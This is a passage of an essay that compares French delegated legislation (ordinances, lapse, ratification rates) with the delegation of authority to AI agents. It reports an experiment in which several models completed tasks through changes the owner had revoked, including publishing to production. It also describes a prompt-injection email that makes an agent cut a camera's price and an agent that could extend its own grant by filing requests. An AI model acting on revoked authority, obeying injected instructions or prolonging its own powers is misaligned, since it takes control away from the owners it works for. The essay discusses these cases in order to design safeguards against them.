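The French government changed on 31 May 2005, during a six-month delegation. The new Prime Minister countersigned an ordinance under it, and a litigant, Schmitt, objected that Parliament had authorised only the previous government. The Conseil d'État (2006) rejected the claim because nothing in the enabling act reserved the power for the ministers then in office. A delegation therefore lasts until its end date, even if the government changes, unless the enabling act or a later statute provides otherwise.

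Governments regularly use delegations granted during the previous presidential term. In the 2017–2022 term, they published 37 ordinances this way. When that term ended, 35 unused delegations were still open, one of them until March 2024. The Sénat found that most such ordinances were technical, since governments tend to use their more political delegations before an election they might lose.

The Schmitt rule, which lets a grant continue when the delegate changes, is a poor default for AI agents. An operator can replace the model behind an agent, rewrite its instructions or connect new tools to it overnight, and the agent's tokens will still work. A new Prime Minister at least answers to the same Parliament and works with the same civil service. A new model may interpret the same instruction differently, and the person who granted the permission may not know anything has changed. Surapani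 and colleagues include a change of model or prompt among the events that should trigger revocation, and would require fresh approval when an agent gains a tool. This would reverse the Schmitt rule by ending the grant when the delegate changes unless someone decides to continue it.

### One task with two tokens

It is easy to set an expiry time on a token but hard to choose a good one, because a task has no fixed end time. Suppose the shop owner's agent starts at 9:00 and changes four prices a minute. It will finish all 400 prices at 10:40.

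If the owner gives the agent an eight-hour token, the token stays valid until 17:00, more than six hours after the task ends. At 14:00 the agent reads a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction to set the price of a camera to one euro. If the agent obeys, the shop's server will accept the change because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, an ordinary token does not let the server distinguish between actions within the token's scope.

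Now suppose that the owner is more cautious and gives the agent a one-hour token to reduce the opportunity for theft. The token expires at 10:00, when the agent has changed 240 prices and has 160 left, so the shop is selling some products at new prices and others at old ones. The owner issues another token and repeats the instruction to raise all prices by 5 percent. If the agent has kept no record of its progress, it starts again from the top of the list and raises the first 240 prices twice. A product that cost €20 goes up to €21 and then to €22.05.

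Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may outlast its task, or may expire before the task is finished and force the agent to obtain new authority without recovering the purpose of the old one. They recommend tracking the lifetimes of both the task and the token, the time of approval, the number of actions taken and whether anyone has revoked the grant.

For the price rise, the owner could allow 400 changes, one for each product, and end the grant after the last change or after two hours, whichever comes first. The shop's software should count the changes, because an agent that has been deceived by a malicious email can't be relied on to report that its task is over. The owner could also write the instruction as a list of final prices, so that an interrupted agent could safely start again, since setting a price to €21 twice does no harm.

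For tasks with no natural end, such as comparing prices with a supplier's list every Monday, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a two-level arrangement instead of a token that lasts for years. The owner gives a standing delegation that cannot itself change anything. Each Monday, the system loads the current version of the owner's rules and uses the delegation to create a short-lived grant for that day's work. The owner doesn't have to approve every run, and a thief who steals Monday's grant can't use it on Tuesday. The standing delegation still needs its own end date, because otherwise the system could keep creating grants indefinitely.

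### How authority goes stale

A permission can become wrong well before it expires. The owner may change the instructions, or someone may add salaries to a document that was harmless when the agent gained access to it. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay, and note that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The problem grows when products store approvals and reuse them in later sessions. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) points out that the consent can then outlast the circumstances in which the user gave it.

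*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all 17 faults. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after something it depended on had changed. For example, if a user approved a script, OpenClaw would still run it after someone had rewritten it. In another case, a queued action went ahead even though the operator had tightened the policy while it waited.

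In the other twelve advisories, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor displayed a command for approval but hid some of its arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific earlier one.

No end date would have prevented those twelve faults, because they could occur a second after the user clicked "allow". A shorter approval would have helped somewhat with the other five, by leaving less time for a script or policy to change. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so the proportions are weak evidence about agents in general. They do show the limits of the first premise, since an end date shortens people's exposure to a bad or forgotten permission but doesn't correct the permission while it lasts.

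### Stopping work that has already started

Someone who notices a problem before the end date can revoke the grant. This works well if the agent is idle, but a busy agent may already have queued jobs, booked something with an outside service or passed part of the task to another agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how little the usual signs that a revocation has succeeded prove.

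| What the owner sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Other agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages carry on |
| The token no longer works | The issuer has revoked that token | Other tokens derived from it still work, and services complete jobs they have already accepted |

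An agent's work can continue after its owner cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program stop. In an example from Zhu and Wang, the agent has already placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider before the owner does this. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

Stopping every agent and job further down the chain could interrupt a worker that is also serving a second person, whose authority nobody has revoked. But if the worker keeps running, it might finish the cancelled purchase under the second person's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore let shared work continue only if the second person's authority is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch.

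The procedure first retires the owner's grant in a central record, so that nobody can derive new permissions from it. Each service that could carry out the agent's actions then blocks requests that depend on the retired grant. The services also account for everything they accepted before the block and for messages still in transit between them. The system declares the authority finished only when these accounts match. If a service can't supply the information, the result remains "indeterminate", however long the owner waits.

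Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with a program that had already scheduled an action before the owner intervened. In two runs with cancellation alone, the system acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect. It also took effect in a run that retired the grant centrally but had no barrier. When they added the barrier, it blocked the action in both runs. It also worked after a restart and against a program using an outdated copy of the records. The tests ran on a local system without outside providers, so they show which part of the design stops a late action, but not how often cancellation fails in practice. The barrier also can't recall a payment that a bank has already accepted.

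Parliament can end a delegation early more easily than an owner can revoke an agent's permissions. It can do so by passing a statute, and a draft ordinance still in a ministry has no force until the government publishes it. The government must take a formal, public step each time it uses the power, whereas an agent may use its permissions hundreds of times an hour, through services its owner has never heard of.

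### Checking authority at the last moment

Under Article 38, the government must publish an ordinance before the delegation period ends, even if it began drafting years earlier. Many agent systems instead check for approval when the agent prepares an action, then carry out the action later without checking again.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which moves the check to the instant when a service makes a change permanent. It requires five things of an approval at that instant. For a change to the price of a camera, they might be as follows:

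- The grant is still live: the owner approved the change and has not withdrawn the approval.
- The premises still hold, meaning the facts behind the approval, such as a current price of €20.
- Any step that had to come first, such as a second person's review, is complete.
- The request matches the approval exactly, for this camera and a price of €21.
- The agent is still allowed to act by this route, and nobody has cancelled the part of the task from which the request comes.

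One approval must meet all the conditions together. In symbols, a service may apply a change if

CTA(*x*, *C*) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*x*, *J*),

where *x* is the exact change together with the current state of the records, *C* is the set of approvals offered in support, and Valid(*x*, *J*) means that approval *J* meets every condition. If one approval has gone stale, another complete one is enough. But the service can't assemble a valid approval from pieces of invalid ones.

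Software can easily make this mistake. Suppose a manager approves a change to a customer's support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. A colleague then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager approves the change for version 8 too, but later withdraws that second approval. The only live approval is now for an old version. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names version 8 will find the first approval and the withdrawn one, and make a change that nobody currently approves.

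Santos-Grueiro's system, called CommitGate, works in these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact change and passes along the identifiers of the approvals it relies on. It can't write or alter the approvals themselves.
2. Trusted software collects signed statements from whoever is responsible for each fact, such as the approval service and the service that holds the tickets.
3. CommitGate verifies the signatures, compares the statements with the current records and looks for one complete approval. If it finds none, it refuses the change.
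4. The service that makes the change repeats the check in the same indivisible operation as the change itself, so that nothing can happen in between.

The last step is difficult if one service stores the approvals and another stores the tickets, because neither can lock the other's records. The approval service then issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, which expires after a short time *τ*. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still happen until the reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro proved that it expires at most *τ* + 2*ε* after it is issued, where *ε* is the largest error in either service's clock.

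CommitGate's reservations involve the same tradeoff as long and short tokens, but on a much smaller time scale. In one test, sixteen programs tried to change different records at the same time. With reservations of a tenth of a second, 95.5 percent of the changes went through. With three tenths of a second, almost all did, but there was also more time in which a withdrawn approval could still take effect. Compared with a simpler authorization check, CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

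The guarantee depends on the designers. Every change has to pass through the check, and someone has to list in advance the facts each approval depends on. If the owner approved the camera's new price because a competitor had raised its own, and nobody listed that as a premise, the system won't detect when the competitor's price falls again.

### What five models did when approval disappeared

A simpler alternative would be to tell agents the rule and trust them to follow it. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 office and software tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which the owner gave it, still held. After the agent began, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal of this, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table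 gives the number of runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change, with no protective check in place.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

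Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the runs. The numbers in the first column are high partly because the test gave the agent no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, but the models still completed between 8 and 13 of those runs without authority (6 of 11 for Fable).

Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. Qwen did worse, partly because it often sent the final change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. An owner can't count on an agent to ask whether it still has permission, and a notice doesn't help if the owner withdraws approval just after the agent last looked. With the check at the point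 of change, no unauthorized change went through, as the design guarantees.

Ordinary measures of success don't reveal the problem. Santos-Grueiro also added revocable approvals to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the approval disappeared just before the agent acted, four of the five models still made the change in every run. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

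In another test, agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. The owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, the version customers use. Without a check on the grant, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published there in all twelve runs, with code that passed its tests. With the check, they published nothing to production, and in eleven of the twelve runs they published instead to staging, a separate test site for which they had a valid grant. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents did not have to work out what they were still allowed to do.

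## Lapse when a deadline is missed

A check at the last moment can stop an agent from making a change, but it doesn't affect changes the agent has already made. Under the second premise, these should last only if the delegator consents. Often the delegator neither consents nor refuses, because nobody has reviewed the changes. Whether the premise is met then depends on the default, which determines what happens to the changes when the delegator does nothing.

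### How an ordinance lapses

To keep an ordinance from lapsing, the government only has to file a ratification bill in either house by the deadline. Otherwise, under Article 38, ordinances "become" lapsed (*deviennent caduques*). The verb suggests that they lose effect from the missed deadline onwards, so what people did under them before then keeps its legal basis. No minister or court has to announce the lapse. Article 38 doesn't settle whether an old rule returns when the ordinance that replaced it lapses.

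Governments sometimes file the ratification bill shortly before the deadline. For a 2016 ordinance on testing self-driving vehicles on public roads, the deadline was 5 February 2017, and the Sénat records a bill tabled on 1 February. For a 2018 ordinance on foreign lawyers, the government filed eleven days before the deadline, according to the tracking table of the Sénat (2026). But governments very rarely miss the deadline. The Sénat found that one of the 773 ordinances published between May 2007 and May 2022 had lapsed. The true rate may be slightly higher, since the deadlines for some of the last ordinances fell after the count ended.

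### The monuments ordinance

Ordinance 2017-651, on historic monuments, was the one that lapsed. Parliament had authorised it in a 2016 act on heritage and artistic freedom. According to Lextenso's *Les nouvelles dispositions relatives aux immeubles classés ou inscrits* (2017), it was meant to clarify and harmonise the criteria and procedures for protection, because some of the existing rules were obsolete or unclear. The government published the ordinance on 28 April 2017 but never tabled a ratification bill, which was due within six months.

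On 18 October, ten days before the deadline, the government tabled bills to ratify three other heritage ordinances. One bill covered Ordinance 2017-650, on another part of the heritage code, which had been published on the same day as the monuments ordinance. The culture minister tabled the other, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2017-1117 du 29 juin 2017* (2017), which covered two more. The Sénat's table lists no reason for the missed deadline. A new government had taken office in May, and it may not have wanted its predecessor's rules on monuments, or it may simply have made a mistake.

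If the omission was deliberate, the government used lapse to remove a whole ordinance after the delegation period ended on 7 July, which Article 38 otherwise forbids. Parliament had no part in that decision, just as it has none when the government keeps an ordinance in force by tabling a bill.

By then the government had issued another ordinance that relied on the April monuments ordinance. Article 6 of the Ministère de la Culture's *Ordonnance no 2017-1134 du 5 juillet 2017* (2017) amended two articles of the heritage code in the wording that the April ordinance had given them, and corrected a cross-reference in one. These amendments were to take effect by 1 January 2018, two months after that wording had lapsed. The July ordinance was one of the two in the culture minister's bill, so it did not lapse with the text it amended.

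A lapse is also easy to overlook. In April 2022, the heritage association Sites & Cités (2022) still listed the monuments ordinance among the texts that implemented the 2016 act, without mentioning that the ordinance had lapsed more than four years earlier.

### Why filing is enough

Carpentier, in *Le Sénat et les ordonnances*, traces the French rule to the decree-laws that governments issued before 1958. The enabling acts for these usually set a date for tabling a ratification bill, and the drafters of Article 38 kept the practice. They did not require a vote, because that would have let Parliament bring down every ordinance "by its silence", as René Cassin, who headed the Conseil d'État, warned in 1958.

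Cassin's concern was reasonable. Parliament may be silent because it objects, because its agenda is full, or because one house is obstructing the other. If silence ended the ordinance, all of these would count as a refusal, whereas under the rule the drafters chose they all count as permission to continue. Carpentier thinks the drafters never meant ratification to be politically optional, even though it is legally optional.

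The reform of the senior civil service shows how little Parliament can do when the government doesn't want a vote. The government issued the ordinance on 2 June 2021 and tabled a ratification bill on 29 July, more than a month before the deadline. In Carpentier's view, it had no intention of having the bill debated. Six senators from the left, right and centre then introduced their own ratification bill purely so that the Senate could reject it, which it did on 6 October by a large majority. The vote had no legal effect, because a member's bill never reaches the other house if the first one rejects it, and the ordinance stayed in force.

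Carpentier criticises the manoeuvre. The senators could have passed a bill to repeal the ordinance. An opposition group could then have put that bill before the National Assembly, which would have rejected it but would at least have had to take a position.

### Stricter rules in Italy and India

Italy has the opposite default. Under Article 77 of its Constitution, the government may issue a decree-law in an extraordinary case of necessity and urgency, and must present it to Parliament the same day. If Parliament doesn't convert the decree into a statute within sixty days of publication, it loses effect retroactively. This can leave people who relied on the decree with no legal basis for what they did, so Article 77 also lets Parliament settle the consequences by law.

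For years Italian governments got around the limit by reissuing the same decree whenever its sixty days ran out. In judgment 360 of 1996, which concerned a long chain of decrees on the reuse of waste, the Constitutional Court held that the government may not reissue an unconverted decree with substantially the same content unless it has new grounds of necessity and urgency. The Court added that Parliament could cure the defect by converting the reissued decree. Systematic reissuing then largely stopped. Governments have since often used confidence votes to get decrees converted in time, which gives members of Parliament little chance to examine them.

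In India, the central and state governments can legislate by ordinance when the legislature is not in session. An ordinance ends six weeks after the legislature reassembles, unless the legislature disapproves it earlier or replaces it with a statute. The economist D. C. Wadhwa found that the state of Bihar had issued 256 ordinances between 1967 and 1981 and kept them in force for one to fourteen years by reissuing them. The Supreme Court ruled on Wadhwa's petition in 1986 and called the practice a fraud on the Constitution. It still allowed a government to reissue an ordinance if the legislature had too much other business or there was an emergency.

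The Court considered Bihar's ordinances again in 2017, in *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar*. The state had taken over 429 private Sanskrit schools through a series of ordinances that began in 1989, none of which it had laid before the legislature. The majority held that laying them was mandatory and that rights created by an ordinance do not automatically outlive it. An effect survives if undoing it would be impracticable or against the public interest. The teachers therefore had no lasting claim to be state employees, but they did not have to repay the salaries they had received.

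Italy's sixty-day limit and India's six-week limit both failed while the government could restart the period, and in both countries a court had to intervene. Italy's rule also does harm that France's avoids, because it applies retroactively to acts that people had every reason to think lawful. Under India's 2017 approach, the measure ends first and each consequence is then assessed separately. This is more careful, but it requires a judge, and the school staff waited about 25 years for a ruling.

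Another reason for caution in copying these rules is that the Italian and Indian governments need no enabling act before they issue such measures, so the later vote is the legislature's first chance to consent. In France, Parliament has already agreed to the subject and purpose. A strict default is easier to justify when the delegator has agreed to nothing beforehand.

### The Senate's proposal of 2021

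In July 2021 a group of senators proposed amending Article 38, chiefly to reverse two 2020 decisions of the Constitutional Council (Sueur, Kanner and colleagues, 2021, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle garantissant le respect des principes de la démocratie*). Under those decisions, an unratified ordinance counts as legislation for some purposes once the delegation period has ended. The senators argued that this gave the government even less reason to seek ratification. Ordinances made up 51 percent of the texts in the domain of statute between 2007 and 2020, so more than half of such law could come into being without a vote on its content. The senators also noted that almost half of all ratifications change the ordinance, so one that never reaches a vote may keep faults that Parliament would have corrected.

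The bill's original draft contained no deadline for ratification, and the Senate added one in committee. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle garantissant le respect des principes de la démocratie* (2021) contains the text the Senate adopted on 4 November. Under that text, an ordinance would lapse unless Parliament ratified it within eighteen months of publication, as Article 74-1 already provides for overseas territories. An ordinance would gain the rank of statute only through express ratification. In 2018 the Senate had suggested much tighter limits of three months to issue the ordinances and one year from the enabling act to ratify them.

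The best argument for the deadline is that the French government controls much of Parliament's agenda. If its ordinances lapsed without a vote, it would have to find time for one to keep them in force, whereas under the present rule it gains nothing by doing so. The government's control of the agenda also weakens Cassin's objection, since a government that wants a vote can usually get one.

Carpentier sympathised with the senators but thought a ratification deadline was probably a bad idea, because it would further constrain Parliament's work. An eighteen-month deadline would have required a vote on each of the 350 ordinances that the government published in the 2017–2022 term, or about 70 a year. Since 2007, Parliament has taken an average of 535 days to ratify the ordinances that it did ratify, only about two weeks less than eighteen months. Many ordinances would probably have missed the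 deadline, unless it had made everyone hurry.

Parliament could most easily meet such a deadline by ratifying ordinances in batches, with a sentence for each, but it would then consent to most of them without examining them. Missing the deadline could also have severe consequences. Under the Senate's rule, the new customs code would lapse on 11 October 2027 if Parliament had not ratified it, after importers and customs officers had used it for more than seventeen months.

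The National Assembly received the text the day the Senate adopted it and referred it to its law committee, where it went no further. When members of Parliament propose a constitutional amendment, both houses must pass it in identical terms and voters must then approve it in a referendum.

### Three defaults for an agent's results

When the owner of a lasting result does nothing, a system can let the result continue, suspend it or reverse it. Under Article 38, an ordinance continues once the government has tabled a ratification bill. Suspension stops a result from having further effects but keeps it intact, so the owner can restart it. This is easier to undo than a lapse in France, after which the government would need a new enabling act or a statute to bring the measure back. Reversal tries to restore the earlier state, as Article 77 of the Italian constitution does.

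Suppose the shop owner's agent finishes its week of chasing unpaid invoices on a Friday. It leaves behind the scheduled job that emails late payers every Monday and a credential that lets a second agent correct invoices. It has refunded €120 to a customer the shop had charged twice, and announced on the shop's website that the owner will waive late fees for anyone who pays by the end of the month. The owner has ten days to decide what to keep, but goes on holiday and doesn't answer.

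| Result | Continue | Suspend | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday emails | Emails go out with nobody checking them | Emails stop, and the owner can restart them | The job disappears, but customers have already received the earlier emails |
| Second agent's credential | An agent the owner may not know about keeps its access | Access stops, perhaps halfway through a correction | Access stops, but the second agent keeps any data it copied |
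| €120 refund | The customer keeps the money | Impossible after the bank has paid | The shop must charge the customer again or ask for the money back |
| Public announcement | More customers rely on it | New readers don't see it | The owner can publish a correction, but people have already read the offer |

Only the scheduled job and the credential can fully lapse. The refund is complete, and although the owner can still take down the announcement, it has already influenced people.

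Even for the scheduled job, the right default depends on what stopping it would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the owner would reject a result after looking at it, *C* the harm that a bad result does if it continues, and *S* the harm of suspending a good one. Suspension is then the better default if

*pC* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the owner would reject the Monday emails. If bad emails would cost €300 in lost business and stopping good ones would cost €20 by delaying payments, suspension avoids an expected loss of €30 and risks one of €18. Suppose instead that the agent had set up a nightly backup of the accounts. An unwanted backup might waste €5 of storage, while a missing one could cost €5,000 after a disk failure, so the backup should continue even with the same 10 percent chance of rejection. The owner's silence shouldn't change the estimated chance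 of rejection much in either case, since the owner may be on holiday and not have looked at anything.

The numbers are hard to know in advance, but the owner can often judge their order of magnitude when granting the permission. The owner's original instruction also matters. If the owner told the agent to set up weekly reminders, the owner has already consented to their purpose, much as Parliament does in an enabling act. If the agent thought of them itself, the owner has given no such consent and is in the position of the Italian Parliament, so the stricter default fits better.

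### Credentials, payments and messages

Unlike the other three results, a credential is a power to act. If it outlives the agent's grant, the agent has extended its own authority through another agent. The second agent's credential should therefore end with the grant on Friday, without a ten-day wait for an answer. The owner can issue a new one.

An abrupt end can still do harm. Suppose the second agent corrects an invoice by cancelling it and then issuing a new one. If its access stops between the two steps, the customer has no invoice. The system should either treat the two steps as one operation or give the agent a very narrow permission to finish the correction. Ending the credential also blocks future reads, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, information already stored in the workflow needs separate controls on its use and release.

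The system can cancel the refund while it is waiting in the shop's own queue. Once the money has arrived, the shop can only compensate for the refund with a second transaction in the other direction.

Programmers often pair each step of a multi-step task with a compensating step, such as a refund for a charge. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Zhou and Zhang warn that this method suits agents poorly. After a delay, an agent may change its plan, split a request or switch to another tool, so the prepared compensating steps may no longer match what happened. Some effects, such as disclosing information to an outsider, have no compensating step.

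Automatic compensation could also turn a correct action into a wrong one. The shop had charged its customer twice, so taking back the €120 because the owner was on holiday would repeat the original mistake. The Indian court avoided a similar mistake when it let the school staff keep their salaries. The better default is to leave a completed payment alone, tell the owner and let the owner decide whether to ask for the money back. The owner can limit the risk by capping the amount the agent may refund.

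The announcement needs more judgement. Some customers may have paid early because of the offer to waive late fees, and if the system deletes the page, they lose the easiest proof of what the shop promised. The owner might have to honour the offer anyway. A reasonable default is to hide the page from new readers, keep a dated copy, and alert the owner that people may have relied on the offer. If the agent had published a list of customers who owed money, the system should hide the page immediately, without waiting for the filing deadline. Hiding it would prevent some of the harm, but it couldn't recall copies people had already made.

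Suspending one result can also break another. The second agent might rely on the Monday job to update the list of unpaid invoices, as the July 2017 ordinance relied on the wording of the monuments ordinance. Before suspending the job, the system should look for anything that depends on it and list these dependencies in its message to the owner. It should also mark the job as suspended wherever the job appears, so that nobody assumes it still works.

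### Renewal by request

Suppose the agent can meet the ten-day deadline by sending the owner a message that asks to keep the Monday emails. If the job can continue while the request is pending, the system has the same weakness as Article 38, because the job continues even if the owner never reads the message. An agent that never misses a deadline would make lapse even rarer than it is in France.

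It would be worse if the ratification request also extended the agent's grant. In France, tabling a ratification bill preserves an ordinance but gives the government no extra time to issue new ones. An agent that could extend its grant by filing requests could do so indefinitely, despite the grant's end date, by producing more results and filing again before each extension ran out.

A request should therefore inform the owner without postponing the deadline. Only the owner, or someone the owner has named, should be able to keep the result or extend the grant. As a result, useful jobs will sometimes stop because their owner is away. Suspending them instead of deleting them limits the harm, and the owner can decide in advance that a few important ones, such as backups, should continue.

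The agent must also not be able to get a new deadline by recreating a job that has lapsed. If the Monday emails lapse and the owner later gives the agent another week to chase invoices, it might set up an identical job with a new ten-day deadline. A ban on identical jobs would miss one that sends the same emails on Tuesdays, so the Italian test of substantially similar content is better, though it takes judgement. Software can compare what the old and new jobs do, whom they affect and which accounts they use, and send close matches to the owner before the new job first runs. A new batch of unpaid invoices would justify asking the owner again, but not restarting the emails without an answer.

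## Ratification and how the French Parliament practises it

Suppose the shop owner returns from holiday, opens the agent's message about the Monday emails and clicks "keep". That click is ratification, because the owner expressly consents to something the agent has already done. If the agent had shown the owner the planned job before scheduling it, the same click would have been prior approval. An enabling act is a vaguer kind of prior approval, since Parliament agrees to a subject and a purpose before seeing any text.

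Ratification also differs from silence and from renewal. An agent assigned to chase invoices for a week might leave behind a job that keeps sending emails. If the owner never responds, the job continues by default, without anyone's consent. If the owner gives the agent another week, it can do more work, but the owner has still not approved the job left from the week before. Parliament likewise ratified nothing when it extended some 90 delegations in March 2020.

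### From implicit to express ratification

Until 2008, Parliament could ratify an ordinance without mentioning ratification. If a later statute amended a provision of the ordinance, courts could treat the amendment as consent to that provision. In *Le Sénat et les ordonnances*, Carpentier cites Conseil d'État rulings of 1957 and 1994 and a Constitutional Council decision of December 2004. The two institutions had disagreed before settling on this approach.

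Implicit ratification has some logic, since a legislature that corrects one article of a text presumably accepts that the article is law. But a member who voted for the correction might not have known that the vote would also ratify the article. Anyone who wanted to know whether Parliament had ratified an ordinance had to search later statutes for amendments and guess how a court would read them.

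The constitutional amendment of July 2008 ended implicit ratification. Jean-Luc Warsmann, who chaired the National Assembly's law committee, had proposed the change. In its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 75193*, published in January 2011, the government said the change was meant to make the law more transparent without reducing the government's means of action. The senators who tried to amend Article 38 in 2021 argued instead that the drafters of 2008 had wanted Parliament to discuss any change in legislation before it was made.

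Express ratification has achieved the government's version of the aim better than the senators'. Anyone can now look up whether Parliament has ratified an ordinance, but requiring express ratification can't make Parliament discuss the ordinance.

The minister also claimed in 2011 that Parliament could no longer amend an ordinance without expressly ratifying it. The Constitutional Council has not enforced such a rule. Carpentier points to a February 2015 decision in which the Council mentioned Parliament amending an ordinance "notably" when ratifying it, which implies that Parliament may do so at other times too. Parliament can therefore amend an ordinance repeatedly and never ratify it.

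Designers of agent software face the same choice. Suppose the owner corrects a spelling mistake in the Monday email. A program that followed the old French rule might record the correction as approval. But the owner may have seen only the text of one email and not realised that a scheduled job sends it every week. Under the current rule, the correction would change the email, but the job would still need ratifying.

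### What a ratifier has to know

Private law has used ratification for longer, usually when an agent has acted without authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, sets few formal requirements for it. People can ratify by their conduct, for example by keeping goods that an agent bought for them without permission.

It is stricter about what the ratifier must know. Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who made it without knowing the material facts and did not realise they were missing them. Suppose an employee with no power to grant credit promises a customer six months to pay. The shop owner approves, thinking the promise covers one €200 invoice, when it covers everything the customer buys that year. The owner is not bound by the approval, because the extent of the promise is a material fact.

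Section 4.06 protects people who were misled or mistaken and so didn't realise they lacked the facts, but not people who knew they hadn't looked. If the owner could see that the employee's message left out the amounts and approved it anyway, the owner has chosen to take the risk and is bound. The third premise, that the delegator examines the results before consenting, is therefore not true of ratification by definition, because a person can validly ratify something without examining it.

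Article 38, by contrast, regulates the form of ratification but doesn't require knowledge, so Parliament can ratify an ordinance that hardly any member has read. This may be unavoidable, since a court could hardly question 925 deputies and senators about what they knew when they voted. The owner of an AI agent is more like the employer in private law. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent, so section 4.06 doesn't apply directly, but it is still a good standard for an approval message, which should contain the facts that would change the owner's mind.

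### Ratification rates

In its study of ordinances from May 2007 to May 2022, the Sénat found that Parliament had ratified 79.6 percent of those published in the first presidential term, 61.3 percent in the second and 20.3 percent in the third. These percentages exaggerate the decline because the study counted ratifications up to 2022. Parliament therefore had at least ten years to ratify the ordinances of the first term, but as little as a few weeks for some of the third. The Sénat also counted how many ratifications came in a later term, which allows a fairer comparison.

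| Presidential term | Ordinances published | Ratified by May 2022 | Ratified within the same term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 152 | 121 (79.6%) | 79 (52.0%) |
| 2012–2017 | 271 | 166 (61.3%) | 104 (38.4%) |
| 2017–2022 | 350 | 71 (20.3%) | 71 (20.3%) |

By this measure, the rate fell from about one in two to one in five. Covid-19 explains only a little of the fall. The government issued 94 ordinances on the health crisis, and Parliament had ratified six of them by May 2022. Without those 94 ordinances, the rate for the third term would be 65 out of 256, or 25 percent.

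The Sénat's *Suivi trimestriel du recours aux ordonnances de l’article 38 de la Constitution* (2022) puts the third-term rate at 21 percent, based on the same 71 ratifications but 340 published ordinances instead of 350. It also gives 72 percent for the first term, without explaining the difference from 79.6. The Sénat's *Ordonnances de l’article 38 de la Constitution* (2023) counts 352 ordinances for the third term, of which Parliament had by then ratified 102, or 29 percent. A term's ratification rate thus keeps rising for years after the term ends, though the 2023 note still calls the effort insufficient.

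The Sénat's latest table, dated 25 August 2026, lists 73 ordinances published since 2 June 2022, counting each once even if it rests on two enabling provisions. It shows a ratifying law for 11 of them, which works out to a ratification rate of 15.1 percent. Some of the 73 are only weeks old, but this does not fully explain the low rate. Parliament had at least 21 months to ratify each of the 50 ordinances published before the end of 2024, and it ratified nine, or 18 percent.

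The Sénat reports that ratification took 535 days on average over the whole period, and that the average fell by about a hundred days between the first and third terms. This may not mean that Parliament became quicker, because the third-term average includes only ordinances ratified by May 2022 and so leaves out the slow ones that were still unratified. For example, Parliament ratified an ordinance on the housing code, published in July 2019, only in April 2024, 1,720 days later.

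### Twenty-one ordinances in one article

It would be unusual for Parliament to ratify the customs code through the bill that the government tabled for that purpose in July 2026. Parliament usually ratifies an ordinance, if it does so at all, in a later and broader law. The Sénat calls this "decoupling" (*découplage*) and found that 77.9 percent of the ordinances ratified between 2007 and 2022 had gone through a second bill. In 45.8 percent of cases, the ratification was added by amendment during the bill's passage. Members of Parliament initiated only about one ratification in five.

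Parliament was already ratifying ordinances through broader laws before ratification rates fell. From the reform of July 2008 to the end of 2010, it ratified 83 ordinances, and according to the government's reply in the Assemblée nationale, only two of them had bills devoted to ratification. In 2019, Parliament ratified about ten ordinances in an act on the health system and about as many in an act on company growth. Of the eleven ratified since June 2022, ten were ratified through broader laws, including two budgets and an act on run-down housing.

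Ratifying an ordinance as part of a broader bill can be sensible. When Parliament is already debating a housing law, the members who know most about housing are taking part, and they can amend a housing ordinance along with the rest of the housing code. But they then have to divide their attention between the ordinance and everything else in the bill.

A labour bill that the government tabled on 7 September 2022 shows how little attention Parliament may have left for ratification. The bill mainly concerned the functioning of the labour market, but Article 5 also ratified 21 ordinances published between March 2020 and April 2022. Most of them had adapted labour law to the epidemic, on matters such as short-time work, paid leave and occupational health. The National Assembly began debating the bill in the chamber on 3 October, less than four weeks after it was tabled.

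The Sénat recounts that in committee the opposition deputy Pierre Dharréville proposed deleting the article to signal to the government that "times must change" and that it should stop bypassing Parliament. The rapporteur, Marc Ferracci, a member of the President's party, replied that the article merely put things in order and complied with Article 38, and that most of the ordinances had already ceased to have effect. The committee rejected Dharréville's amendment.

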